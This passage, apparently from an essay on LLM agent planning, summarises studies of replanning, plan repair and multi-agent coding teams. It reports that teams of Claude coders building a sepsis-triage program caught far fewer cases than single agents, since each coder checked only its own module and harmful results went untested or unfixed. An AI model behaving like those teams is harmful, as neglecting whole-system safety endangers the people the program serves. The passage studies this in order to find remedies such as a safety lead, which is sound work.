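A false assumption does less damage if the executor tests it before the rest of the plan depends on it. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of handling unknowns. An aggressive agent guesses everything it can't see and plans all the way to the goal. A conservative agent plans only as far as its observations allow, acts, observes again and then makes a new plan.

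The tests used two text worlds with 100 tasks each. In one, the agent has to reach a coin in a building of nine rooms without knowing how the rooms connect. In the other, it has to move an object from one room of a house to another. One model does all the planning, so this too tests the method rather than a split between a stronger and a weaker model.

Both kinds of agent solved similar numbers of tasks. Conservative agents generally attempted fewer impossible actions but called the model more often. In the coin world, guessing without information saved few calls, because each wrong guess led to a new plan. With accurate statistics about the building, such as an 83% chance that room 3 is west of room 8, the aggressive agents needed about 40% fewer calls than the conservative ones.

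But the conservative agents never received those statistics, so the experiment can't show how much of the 40% came from planning further ahead and how much from knowing more. The statistics also came from the test problems themselves, so they were always reliable. The models that used them to write formal descriptions of the building treated them almost as facts, which would be risky if the statistics were wrong.

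Distractions also reduce accuracy more when a model writes a complete plan than when it chooses only the next step. When Sun and colleagues added irrelevant tools to the list a planner could choose from, GPT-5's share of correct complete plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, while its share of correct next steps fell only from 85.3% to 78.7%.

Planning in short stretches means paying for the stronger model to read the progress each time. That is worthwhile when a failed action is expensive or irreversible, such as sending a customer a wrong invoice. For edits that a developer can easily undo, a full plan is usually better. Huang and colleagues also tried a compromise in which the agent starts with a full plan and switches to short stretches after a set number of failures. When the model wrote its plans directly, this reduced failed actions and needed nearly as few calls as always planning in full.

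### What replanning costs

Replanning late wastes work. In failed runs that *Plan-and-Patch* analyzed, the executor had used 56% of its tokens before the point of failure on ALFWorld and 82% on TextCraft, a crafting game. Starting again repeats that work. To keep it, the new plan has to leave the completed steps unchanged, but only 38% to 74% of the repaired plans did so and had a valid format, even with a reference to guide the repair.

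Wei proposes trying the smallest repair first. The system retries the failed step, then changes a small part of the plan, and writes a new plan only if both fail. Each stage has a limit, so the system can't loop forever. This order suits execution errors, but if the plan itself is wrong, the retries are wasted. It would make sense to skip them when a result contradicts an assumption in the plan, such as that every customer record has a time zone.

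A new plan may also keep the old mistake. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. In 34 of them, agents responded to a problem, usually by retrying or replanning, but never fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the assumption behind it, so the problem came back in another form. Going back to a saved state wouldn't have helped in 56 of the 95 runs, because the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, and the agent would have repeated it. A request for a new plan should therefore include the evidence against the old one and the question of which assumption that evidence disproves.

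### Making someone responsible for the whole

Even with a good plan, each agent may check only its own part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams in which a manager divided a programming task among eight coders, all running on the same Claude model.

One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide how far to favour safety over cost. The experiment compared each team's choice with that of a single agent using the same model.

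| Model | Change in the share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 point |

On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a more capable model doesn't reliably close the gap, and a small gap on one task doesn't predict a small gap on another.

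Teams building the sepsis program tested the complete program less often than single agents did, found harmful results less often, and were less likely to fix the ones they found. Coders tended to stay within their own modules. In a statistical analysis, the differences in testing, finding and fixing accounted for 84% of the safety gap on the sepsis task, though the connection was weaker for the recommender. The analysis relies on another Claude model's reading of the transcripts, and it can't rule out that teams differed in some other way that also affected safety.

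The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file. Averaged across models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points over an ordinary team. The lead alone added 26 points and the document alone added 15. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to focus on safety, and neither did telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole program.

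In the invoice repair, a lead would export invoices issued at many different hours and compare their dates with the original bug report. That would expose the double conversion, which neither subtask's own test could find. A model other than the planner should do this final comparison, working from the original report instead of the plan. The planner has already seen the whole task, but if it misread the bug report when planning, it could easily misread it again when checking.
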